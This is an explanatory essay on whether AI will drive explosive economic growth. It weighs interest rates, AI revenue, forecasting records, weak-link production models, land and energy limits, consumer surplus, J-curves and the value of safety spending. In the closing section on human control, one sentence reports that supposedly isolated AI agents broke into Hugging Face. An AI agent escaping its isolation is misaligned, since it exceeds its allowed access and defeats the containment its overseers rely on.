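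In September 2026 Roytburg wrote that real interest rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about −1% in 2021, so the increase implies a yield of 2 to 3% in 2026. Investors who confidently expected 10% growth for most of the next decade would demand far more. The rise is also weak evidence of a coming AI boom, because over the same period central banks raised rates sharply to fight inflation and governments borrowed heavily.

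Interest rates at this level are consistent with some investors taking rapid growth seriously. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will run ten percentage points above normal in the second half of the next ten years. That would add an average of five points a year over the full ten years, so a 10% chance of it should raise the ten-year rate by about half a point. An increase that small would be impossible to distinguish from the other influences on rates.

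The test can also fail if investors are wrong. Someone who foresees an AI boom can bet on higher rates, but may lose money for years while waiting for others to agree, so there is little pressure to correct the market. The formula also treats everybody as having the same income. If savers expect AI to enrich a few owners and threaten their own jobs, they may save more, which would hold rates down even if total output were about to soar. Interest rates in 2026 are therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about whether it will happen.

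### Revenue and the forecasts that were too low

Spending on AI has grown much faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

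This is the strongest economic evidence against the view that AI changes little, because customers are paying for AI and coming back to buy more. The software company that raised its spending on Claude Code twentyfold presumably thought the tool was worth the money. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and part of it comes from customers abroad. It is also small compared with the investment it has to justify. In October 2026, Fortune reported capital spending plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total about $740 billion for the year, though some of that is unrelated to AI.

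Todd collected the revenue figures for a wider review of the accuracy of AI forecasts, published in October 2026. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were the only group to be slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054.

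The errors were smaller over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts of AI's ability to use a computer and fix software were also fairly close, although the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. The larger errors seem to come when people forecast more than a year ahead, which anyone predicting AI's economic effects has to do.

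One result in Todd's scoring favours the sceptics. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and he agrees that there have been none. Their economic forecasts were roughly right even though they badly misjudged what AI would be able to do. Someone who had known the 2026 test scores in advance might well have predicted the economy less accurately than they did.

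### Whether the data can tell the two views apart

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to take decades, which implies that AI would hardly change national output in 2026. Many people who expect a transformation predicted much the same for that year. Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably go on "pretty much as normal for a while", and Amodei allows up to five years between AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore cannot settle their disagreement, and is evidence only against people who expected a transformation almost at once. Catalini and colleagues came close to predicting that in February 2026, but the 12 to 24 months they allowed have not yet passed.

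The two views differ more clearly about the next few years, and a large effect would show up in the statistics much sooner than a small one. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.2 percentage points. The average over *n* years is then uncertain by about 1.2/√*n* points, and a change is detectable once it is twice as large as that. An increase of three points would be detectable within a year, while an increase of half a point, like the one Cowen expects for GDP, would take about 23 years.

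Software may give an earlier answer. If the problem is mainly delay, the many projects developers started with AI should turn into releases over the next year or two, and people should begin to use them. If releases and downloads stay flat while AI writes more and more code, the stages of work done by humans are holding output back. The hours people spend with AI may also help answer the question. A typical executive so far uses it for 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so the economy of 2026 offers little evidence of what happens when AI does most of the work.

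## Whether AI that could do all human work would remove the limits

Cunningham's main objection is that a limit set by tasks only people can do disappears once machines can do them all. He defines AGI as covering every human task, including physical ones, so if people are still a bottleneck anywhere in production, AGI has not arrived. He infers that economists who forecast small gains because of weak links must think AGI is decades away, and he asks why they are so confident of that.

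His reasoning holds for tasks that people keep because machines cannot do them. But people may also keep a task because the law requires a person or because customers prefer one. Production also needs things that workers don't supply, such as land, buildings and power, and these could limit output however many capable machines there are.

### A hundred million AI workers

Cunningham's example starts with 100 million AI workers, each equal to one human worker, and their number doubles every year. He bases the starting figure on the number of AI chips likely to exist in 2030, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and assumes that all the AI workers are in the United States. He then uses a standard model of production in which labour has a weight of two-thirds and capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) a weight of one-third.

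He writes that doubling the labour force would raise GDP by a third each year. The model gives a larger increase of 59% if capital stays fixed, because output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. But the labour force would not double at first. The United States already has about 167 million human workers, so the first 100 million AI workers would raise the total by 60%, and the next 100 million by another 37%.

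Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the same idea as a formula:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Because the formula adds human and machine labour, a shortage of people cannot limit output if there are enough machines. Korinek assumes that capable robots follow soon after AGI, though he thinks they will probably take more than five years.

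A shortage of capital can still limit output. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, this time between capital and labour. Cunningham's model sets σ at 1, whereas the studies that Jones and Tonetti rely on put it between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the effect of his AI workers under three values of σ. It assumes that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, that the country invests 20% of its output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. It also assumes that technology does not change and nothing else runs short.

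| Year | Workforce, people and AI | Output at σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times today's | 1.4 times today's | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 308 | 97 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

By the tenth year, output is growing by 88% a year at σ = 1, close to the annual doubling Cunningham predicts, but by only 20% at σ = 0.5 and 8% at σ = 0.3. Growth is far above normal at all three values, as he concludes, but it comes close to annual doubling only at σ = 1.

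### When capital is the bottleneck

The last two growth rates hardly depend on the number of AI workers. If AI labour were free and unlimited but the country had only today's capital, the weak-link formula would apply, with labour, which earns two-thirds of income, as the unlimited part. Output would rise by a factor of 3^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3 at σ = 0.5 and 1.6 at σ = 0.3.

After that jump, output grows as fast as the country can build capital:

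1. Today, a dollar of capital supports 40 cents of output a year (1/2.5).
2. With unlimited labour, it supports $1.20 at σ = 0.5 or 64 cents at σ = 0.3.
3. Investing 20% of that output adds 24 or 13 cents of new capital, while 5 cents' worth wears out.
4. Capital, and output with it, therefore grows by about 19% or 8% a year.

The same steps give about 3% for today's economy, which is roughly right. The growth would also last, because there would always be enough workers for new machines. Even the lower figure is well above the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, and neither figure depends on new inventions.

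But AI workers would cost money, because they need chips and, for physical work, robot bodies. An American worker now produces about $180,000 a year with about $450,000 of capital. The next table shows how long-run growth depends on the price of a machine that replaces one worker, assuming the machine lasts as long as other capital and firms choose the cheapest mix of machine workers and other equipment. It leaves out the cost of electricity.

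| Price of a machine worker | σ = 0.5, 20% invested | σ = 0.3, 20% invested | σ = 0.5, 40% invested | σ = 0.3, 40% invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 19% | 8% | 43% | 21% |
| $10,000 | 11% | 6% | 28% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 4% | 3% | 12% | 10% |

If machines that could do all human work cost $100,000 each, growth would stay close to normal unless the country invested far more than it does now. So the price of AI labour matters as much as its abilities. A robot that works day and night works about as many hours as four people, so a $100,000 robot might belong nearer the middle row. Chips and robots also wear out faster than buildings, which would lower all the figures that involve them.

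Investment would probably rise, because machines this productive would earn their owners very high returns. If AI labour were free, a dollar of capital would earn 64 cents to $1.20 a year before accounting for wear. China has invested around 40% of its output for long periods, so the right-hand columns are plausible.

### From fast growth to explosive growth

So far the calculation gives fast but steady growth. Growth that keeps accelerating also requires new ideas, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, explains. Doubling every worker, building and machine should double output, because the country could set up an identical copy of each factory and the copies can all use the same ideas. If machines replace workers, people can build everything that needs doubling. Any improvement in ideas along the way then makes output more than double.

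Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have assembled the main case for explosive growth. They allow for obstacles such as regulation and physical limits, and put the chance of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such results are highly sensitive to how much output rises when everything people can build is doubled. If output slightly less than doubles, growth slows over time, whereas if it slightly more than doubles, output accelerates toward infinity. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite output, but it does little to rule out very fast growth. Suppose land and other fixed things have a weight of 10%, so that doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.87. Capital that starts growing by 19% a year would still be growing by 14% after a tenfold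 increase, and by 10% after a hundredfold increase.

AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* gives a broader warning that is harder to answer. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the setting a model was built for, but these are more likely to matter the further the model is taken from that setting. For example, assuming that investors can always find builders, permits and sites for new factories is harmless when growth is 2%, but doubtful when it is 19%.

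### Five conditions and a bet

AI that could do all human work would make some of Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth much more likely to hold, but it would not guarantee any of them.

| Condition | What AI able to do all work would change |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | It makes this possible, but firms still have to adopt it and laws have to allow it |
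| People go on spending heavily on what machines make | It removes jobs too messy for machines, but not scarce materials or a taste for human service |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | It raises the return on investment but may cut the wages that buyers live on |
| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much value | It could strengthen both attackers and defenders |
| AI automates research and technology improves explosively | It removes the shortage of researchers, but slow experiments remain |

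The five conditions are not independent, since cheap and capable robots would help meet the first, second and fifth together. Multiplying their separate chances would therefore understate the chance of meeting all five. If each had a 70% chance, for example, multiplying would give 17%. The fifth is also not strictly necessary, because enough investment in cheap machine workers gives double-digit growth without new technology.

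The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. If AI pushes wages down, workers buy less, but the income goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines, and GDP counts both. The difficulty is finding things worth producing. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticizes economic research on AI because nearly all studies estimate how much it could raise productivity and few examine what the extra output would be for.

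Growth of 19% a year for 15 years would give people nearly 14 times as much as they have now. American income per person has grown about twentyfold since 1870, and people found uses for the extra income largely because inventors kept creating new things to buy. This suggests that human wants set no fixed limit on growth, but the twentyfold increase took a century and a half.

Moll's bet against 15% growth gives some idea of his confidence. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he put up $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho put up another $200,000 against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas co-wrote the article announcing the bet but is not a party to it.

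MacAskill's side wins only if GDP per person rises at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Recovery from a slump therefore does not count. If GDP per person fell by 10% and then grew by 17%, it would be only about 5% above its old peak.

At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll's side of the bet therefore shows that Moll thinks 15% growth by 2033 is less than 20% likely. It doesn't show whether 5% growth is more likely than 9%.

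### Land, energy and robots

Korinek writes that once people can build both machines and labour, fixed inputs no longer hold back growth. But his formula for the age of AGI leaves out land, which his formula for farming societies includes. AGI does not create land, so the limit disappears because of that omission. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually become bottlenecks, so the useful question is how soon they will.

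Suppose land and natural resources receive 10% of all income and everything else becomes unlimited. The weak-link formula then caps output at ten times today's level if σ = 0.5, and at 2.7 times if σ = 0.3. At a steady 19% a year in the first case, or 8% in the second, output would reach the cap in about 13 years, but growth would start slowing well before then. The real limits are probably looser, because people would build taller, recycle metals and open new mines. Even so, land could begin to limit growth within a decade or two of very fast growth.

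Electricity could become a limit sooner. A hundred million H100s, at about a kilowatt each, would use about 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of what the United States uses on average. If their number doubled every year with no gain in efficiency, within three years they would need more than the country's entire present supply. Newer chips do more work per watt, and other countries could host some of the chips, but an AI workforce could keep doubling every year only if power generation or efficiency grew nearly as fast.

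The more distant limits leave more room for growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, while the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would match all that sunlight in 13 years. If it grew by 8% a year, that would take about 120 years. Physical limits therefore rule out output doubling every year for decades, unless each unit of output needs ever less energy, but they allow growth that would still be extraordinary by past standards.

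In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AGI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises endlessly. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work, and people may keep only tasks that growth does not depend on. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

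*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption, about how much computing different tasks need. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. In the paper's example, physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as office tasks. If computing power grows by 22% a year, machines can take over the office tasks after about 12 years and the physical ones after 92. Between those two points, people earn half of all income.

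The 80-year gap depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every year, as Cunningham assumes, the two dates would come after about 3 and 27 years. Bara's result also concerns who earns the income, not how fast it grows. In his model σ is 1, so relying on human physical work slows growth without stopping it, and output would still grow by about 10% a year during the 80-year gap. A shortage of robots would keep gains small only if office work done by machines were also a poor substitute for physical work.

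### Services people want from people

People may want some services because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls these services the relational sector and expects workers to move there as machines take over the production of ordinary goods, as earlier workers moved from farms to factories and offices. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists sport, art, religion and human connection among the roles that people could keep permanently. He suggests the "human touch" could become the bottleneck in the part of the economy that serves people.

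Cunningham answers that such preferences affect how income is divided but do not stop the output of everything else from doubling every year. This is true, but GDP may not double with it, because statisticians weight each good by how much people spend on it. The economist Philip Trammell gives a formula for people's satisfaction that shows how this could happen, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026):

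satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human service, so these people have only a mild taste for human service. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, and doubling them again adds almost nothing to GDP.

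Trammell nevertheless thinks human services will probably not dominate. One of his reasons is that they take up the customer's time. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else, so as machine-made entertainment improves, even a free concert may not be worth attending. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and would not switch back even if the driver cost nothing. Cunningham notes that the long-run trend also favours machines, since people gave up local tailors and musicians for catalogues and recordings. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of GDP, and the wages paid there less than 0.6%.

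His other reason is that plenty of things besides human service could absorb the spending. These have different implications for growth, which is not his subject:

- Beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths are scarce whatever machines can do, so spending on them would hold growth down just as spending on human services would.
- Weapons, lawsuits and advertising are contests, in which each side wants more than its rival has. Machines could supply ever more of them and GDP would rise, but people might be no better off.
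- Longer lives and newly invented products may stay valuable however much people already have. If machines can supply them, growth can continue.

A taste for human service could therefore limit AI's economic effects, but this is less certain than it first appears, because people would have to tire of everything machines make, including things nobody has invented yet.

### Growth scenarios for 2030

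Anthropic's research institute has published scenarios that stop well short of full automation. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model AI doing a growing share of office and professional work by 2030, with no rapid progress in robotics. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5 and assign no probabilities to the results.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
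|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | more than double | 32% higher | 15.4% |

MacAskill would narrowly win his bet in the extreme scenario, even though people would still do 70% of tasks without AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a different model in which growth is faster still and could exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth can be this fast before AGI because it depends on how quickly automation spreads as well as how many tasks are already automated.

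The size of the gain also depends on the supply of capital. If that supply responds weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at today's returns, GDP is 43% higher.

Growth at the extreme rate could not last long without robots. Office and professional work receives about 37% of income in the model. By the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, making all of that work unlimited would raise output by at most 60% if nobody changed jobs. If all the freed workers and capital moved to other tasks and were equally productive there, output could reach about 2.6 times its level without AI. Starting from the 32% gain of 2030, growth at the extreme rate would hit these limits after roughly one and a half to five years, unless extra investment raised them.

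The three scenarios stay close together until the end of 2027, so ordinary statistics from before then would not rule out the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the answers into the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Economists asked to assume very capable AI forecast much less growth than these models do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, robots can help in any home or factory, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI counts as having an ability only if it can match people on both cost and reliability. The scenario specifies what AI can do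 but leaves respondents to judge how widely people would use it.

Assuming all this, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% without the assumption. GDP in 2050 would then be 25% larger. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and a slower "moderate" one a 47% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

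Cunningham finds the 3.5% forecast hard to believe. The rapid scenario is close to his own definition of AGI, and it leaves 20 more years for AI to improve. He estimates that the experts expect growth to be 1.5 percentage points a year higher in this scenario than with slow AI progress. Some people told him they had given moderate forecasts because AGI might also shrink the economy. He replies that their pessimistic forecasts should then be lower in the rapid scenario, but they are mostly higher.

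The scenario covers "most" tasks, not all, so weak links could remain. Suppose AI takes over 80% of human work and can do an unlimited amount of it. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 39% if nobody changes jobs. This adds about 1.6 points to annual growth over 20 years, almost exactly what the experts forecast. But if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output triples, which adds more than 5 points a year. The forecast fits the scenario only if σ is very low and most displaced workers find little other work.

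The requirement that AI be as cheap as people helps to explain a slow start, since automation pays off only as machines become cheaper than workers. But this reasoning supports the forecast for 2050 only if AI labour stops getting much cheaper after 2030, which would be a sharp break with the history of computing.

Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow diffusion can explain a weak effect in 2035, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2050. Even if adoption closed only half of the very large gap in 20 years, the gain would be more than 25% of GDP.

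The median forecast thus looks too low for the scenario as described, though many economists were far from certain of their forecasts. Their combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year by 2050. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This counts against Cunningham's suspicion that those who expect small effects do not believe in AGI.

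## Large changes that output statistics miss

The economists in that survey were forecasting GDP, and AI could matter a great deal without changing GDP much. Firms may be making investments that statisticians do not count, and people may be getting valuable services for free. AI could also lengthen lives or help someone cause a disaster while growth stays close to 2%.

### Investment that statisticians do not count

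In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why productivity may look worst while firms are putting the most effort into a new technology. To use the technology well, firms have to train people and redesign their work. This creates intangible capital, which is valuable to the firm but mostly missing from the national accounts.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys an AI system and takes 20 employees off their usual jobs for two years to redesign how the firm works. Then those 20 return to their usual jobs, and annual sales rise to $12 million.

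| Year | Output sold | Redesign work, at cost | Measured output per worker | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $8 million | $2 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $8 million | $2 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $12 million | none | $120,000 | $110,000 |

The correction for years 1 and 2 adds the redesign work to output, because the staff were producing something useful that the firm did not sell. The correction for year 3 subtracts $1 million, a 25% return on the $4 million the firm invested. Economists would treat the same return on machines as income from capital, not as a gain in efficiency.

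Measured productivity therefore falls by 20% even though nothing has got worse. It then jumps by 50% in one year, although the firm is only 10% more efficient than when it started. On a chart, the dip and the climb look roughly like a J. Across a whole economy the two errors partly cancel, because some firms are still investing while others already benefit. The distortion is greatest when many firms start or stop investing at the same time.

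Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if it counted the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software. If that gap had built up evenly over the 30 years after Solow's complaint about computers, the official figures would have missed about half a percentage point of growth a year. That is a lot compared with normal growth, but adding it would not make ordinary growth explosive.

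### When a J-curve is only an excuse

Several recent papers report J-curves for AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that production suffered at first when firms adopted industrial AI, then improved at most of them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large companies outside the technology sector had lower profit margins early in adoption and higher ones at advanced stages, but it finds no clear J-curve among technology firms. It notes that the companies with the most to gain may adopt AI most aggressively, so AI may not be the reason for their higher margins.

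The evidence from banks is less convincing. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) compares American banks before and after they first mention generative AI in their regulatory filings. Their return on assets, relative to other banks, was falling beforehand and then improved by 0.4 percentage points in the quarter of the first mention. The paper attributes the earlier decline to the cost of preparation. But redesigning work would rarely raise profits in the same quarter, and a bank may prefer to announce its AI plans when business is going well.

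Almost any disappointing result could be the bottom of a J-curve, so the idea needs tests it can fail. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming delayed gains whenever early performance is weak. One test is whether firms are investing enough to hide the growth. If AI were adding three points a year to true output and none of it appeared in the statistics, firms would need to put about 3% of all output into uncounted work in the first year and about 14% by the fifth. Two-thirds of the American firms using AI last winter used it only to help people with existing tasks, so redesign on that scale seems unlikely.

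The dip also has to end, and firms that reorganised around AI early should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that did not. If they are still behind after five years, the money they spent was probably wasted. Anyone who relies on a J-curve should therefore say in advance how long the dip will last. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that national productivity data were beginning to show gains from AI. If these gains are the climb after a dip, the official figures will soon exaggerate AI's contribution.

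### What people would accept to give up chatbots

GDP leaves out most of what people gain from a free service, such as a chatbot's answer that saves them an accountant's fee. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of AI tools to their users by asking Americans who use them whether they would give them all up for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access. Multiplying by 12 and by the number of users gives a yearly total.

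| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth over that period came from new users.

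These gains are much larger than what consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer spending on such tools at about $14 billion in 2025. They also cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3% of the total benefits of major technologies in the late 20th century.

The consumer surplus that GDP misses here is modest so far compared with the whole economy. It rose by $67 billion in a year, about 0.2% of American GDP, so including it would have raised growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the normal rate. The comparison is loose because GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from everything else, including tap water.

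The estimate depends heavily on the 12% of users who said in March that they would not give up AI even for $500. If each is counted at $500, the most anyone was offered, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. If they would really have wanted $1,000, the average would be about $185. But people may exaggerate in a survey, when they don't have to give anything up. And almost half of the users used AI for work, so GDP may already include some of the value they describe, as part of what their employers sell.

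### Longer lives

Jones suggests that AI's effect on health could matter much more than its effect on consumption. The richer people are, the less they gain from another purchase, whereas an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they already have. He has tried to measure how much GDP leaves out by comparing France with the United States. French GDP per person is about two-thirds of the American figure, but French people have more leisure and more equal incomes, and they live two and a half years longer. Each of these differences adds about ten percentage points to his measure of welfare, which brings France to around 95% of the American level.

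American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe to make a road. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, nearly three times the average yearly income of about $90,000. A treatment that gave everybody one more healthy year would therefore be worth almost three years' income to each person. But GDP might hardly change, and it could even fall if a cheap pill replaced an expensive operation.

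Timothy Taylor writes in Conversable Economist that AI-based research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life. He thinks such gains could matter more for human well-being than faster growth.

Health gains are a good reason not to judge AI by GDP alone, but slow trials and drug approvals could delay them as much as the economic gains. Longer lives would be easy to detect, though, because governments already record deaths and life expectancy.

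### Why damage can come before growth

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can badly damage the whole chain. In the weak-link model, with 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one task infinitely productive raises output by about 5%, while cutting one task's capacity by 90% lowers output by 31%. If one task stops completely, output falls to zero until somebody restores that task.

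Cyberattacks are an example. Thousands of firms have to adopt AI and reorganise around it before it raises national output, but a single malicious group can do damage without waiting for anyone else. A 2026 commentary on interest.co.nz points out that defenders must protect everything, while an attacker needs to find only one important weakness. According to The Bhutanese's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived*, companies can take months or years to update their software. Slow organisations therefore delay both the benefits of AI and repairs to the flaws it helps attackers find.

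Jones takes the danger seriously, even though growth stays slow for decades in many of his simulations. He said in a podcast interview (McDowell, 2026) that AI either can already do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer or will be able to in less than five years, so people "definitely have to worry" about attacks on the power grid or the financial system.

Attackers also have weak links, however. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Imas and his colleagues think AI agents in business also lack the ability to coordinate. The largest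 attacks may therefore have to wait for the same improvement that would let AI-run firms grow, though smaller attacks need much less coordination.

GDP is a poor measure of harm, too. If the whole economy stopped for a week, it would lose about 2% of a year's output, roughly one year of normal growth. That figure would leave out the fear and most of the suffering. Spending on repairs after a disaster can even increase GDP, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes.

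### How much risk growth is worth

Jones has asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The answer depends on γ from the interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In his deliberately simple model, people would accept a one-in-three risk if γ is 1, but only 2% if it is 2 and 0.5% if it is 3. Jones was surprised by the first result and says he would never take such a risk himself. If AI also halved death rates, people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about one in four, because they would be weighing the risk of extinction against longer lives as well as higher incomes.

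Jones uses similar reasoning to estimate the value of safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income. If that risk is spread over 20 years, people should be willing to spend roughly 5% of GDP a year to remove it. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up 4% of GDP to reduce a death risk of about 0.3%. He thinks spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. In 2025, he guessed that actual spending was closer to $1 billion.

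These calculations are only as reliable as the assumed risk, and they leave out how much safety the money would buy, as Jones acknowledges. But they don't depend on AI raising growth soon. Someone who expects 2% growth for the next 30 years and a 1% chance of catastrophe has as much reason to spend on safety as someone who expects 10% growth and the same risk.

### Whether human control limits the harm

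Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people and organisations will mostly keep control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of many jobs. On this view, the slow spread of AI gives people time to adapt before they rely on it for anything important. A hospital or bank that decides what its AI may do can start with minor tasks and stop when something goes wrong.

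This argument is good for accidents in organisations that have something to lose, but weaker for deliberate misuse, where the person who controls the AI wants to do harm. Control can also fail, as it did when supposedly isolated AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from damage. A hospital that can work for a week using paper records, or a payment system with an independent backup, can keep operating when a part it depends on fails. This limits the harm from an attack even when nobody foresaw it.

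Jones wants to go further and slow AI down with a very heavy tax on AI chips, perhaps ten times their price, with the money going to safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The tax would also delay any medical benefits from AI, which Jones accepts. Whether the delay is justified depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and growth forecasts provide very little evidence about that. Resilience is easier to justify, because hospitals and banks also need backups for storms, faulty updates and attacks that involve no AI.
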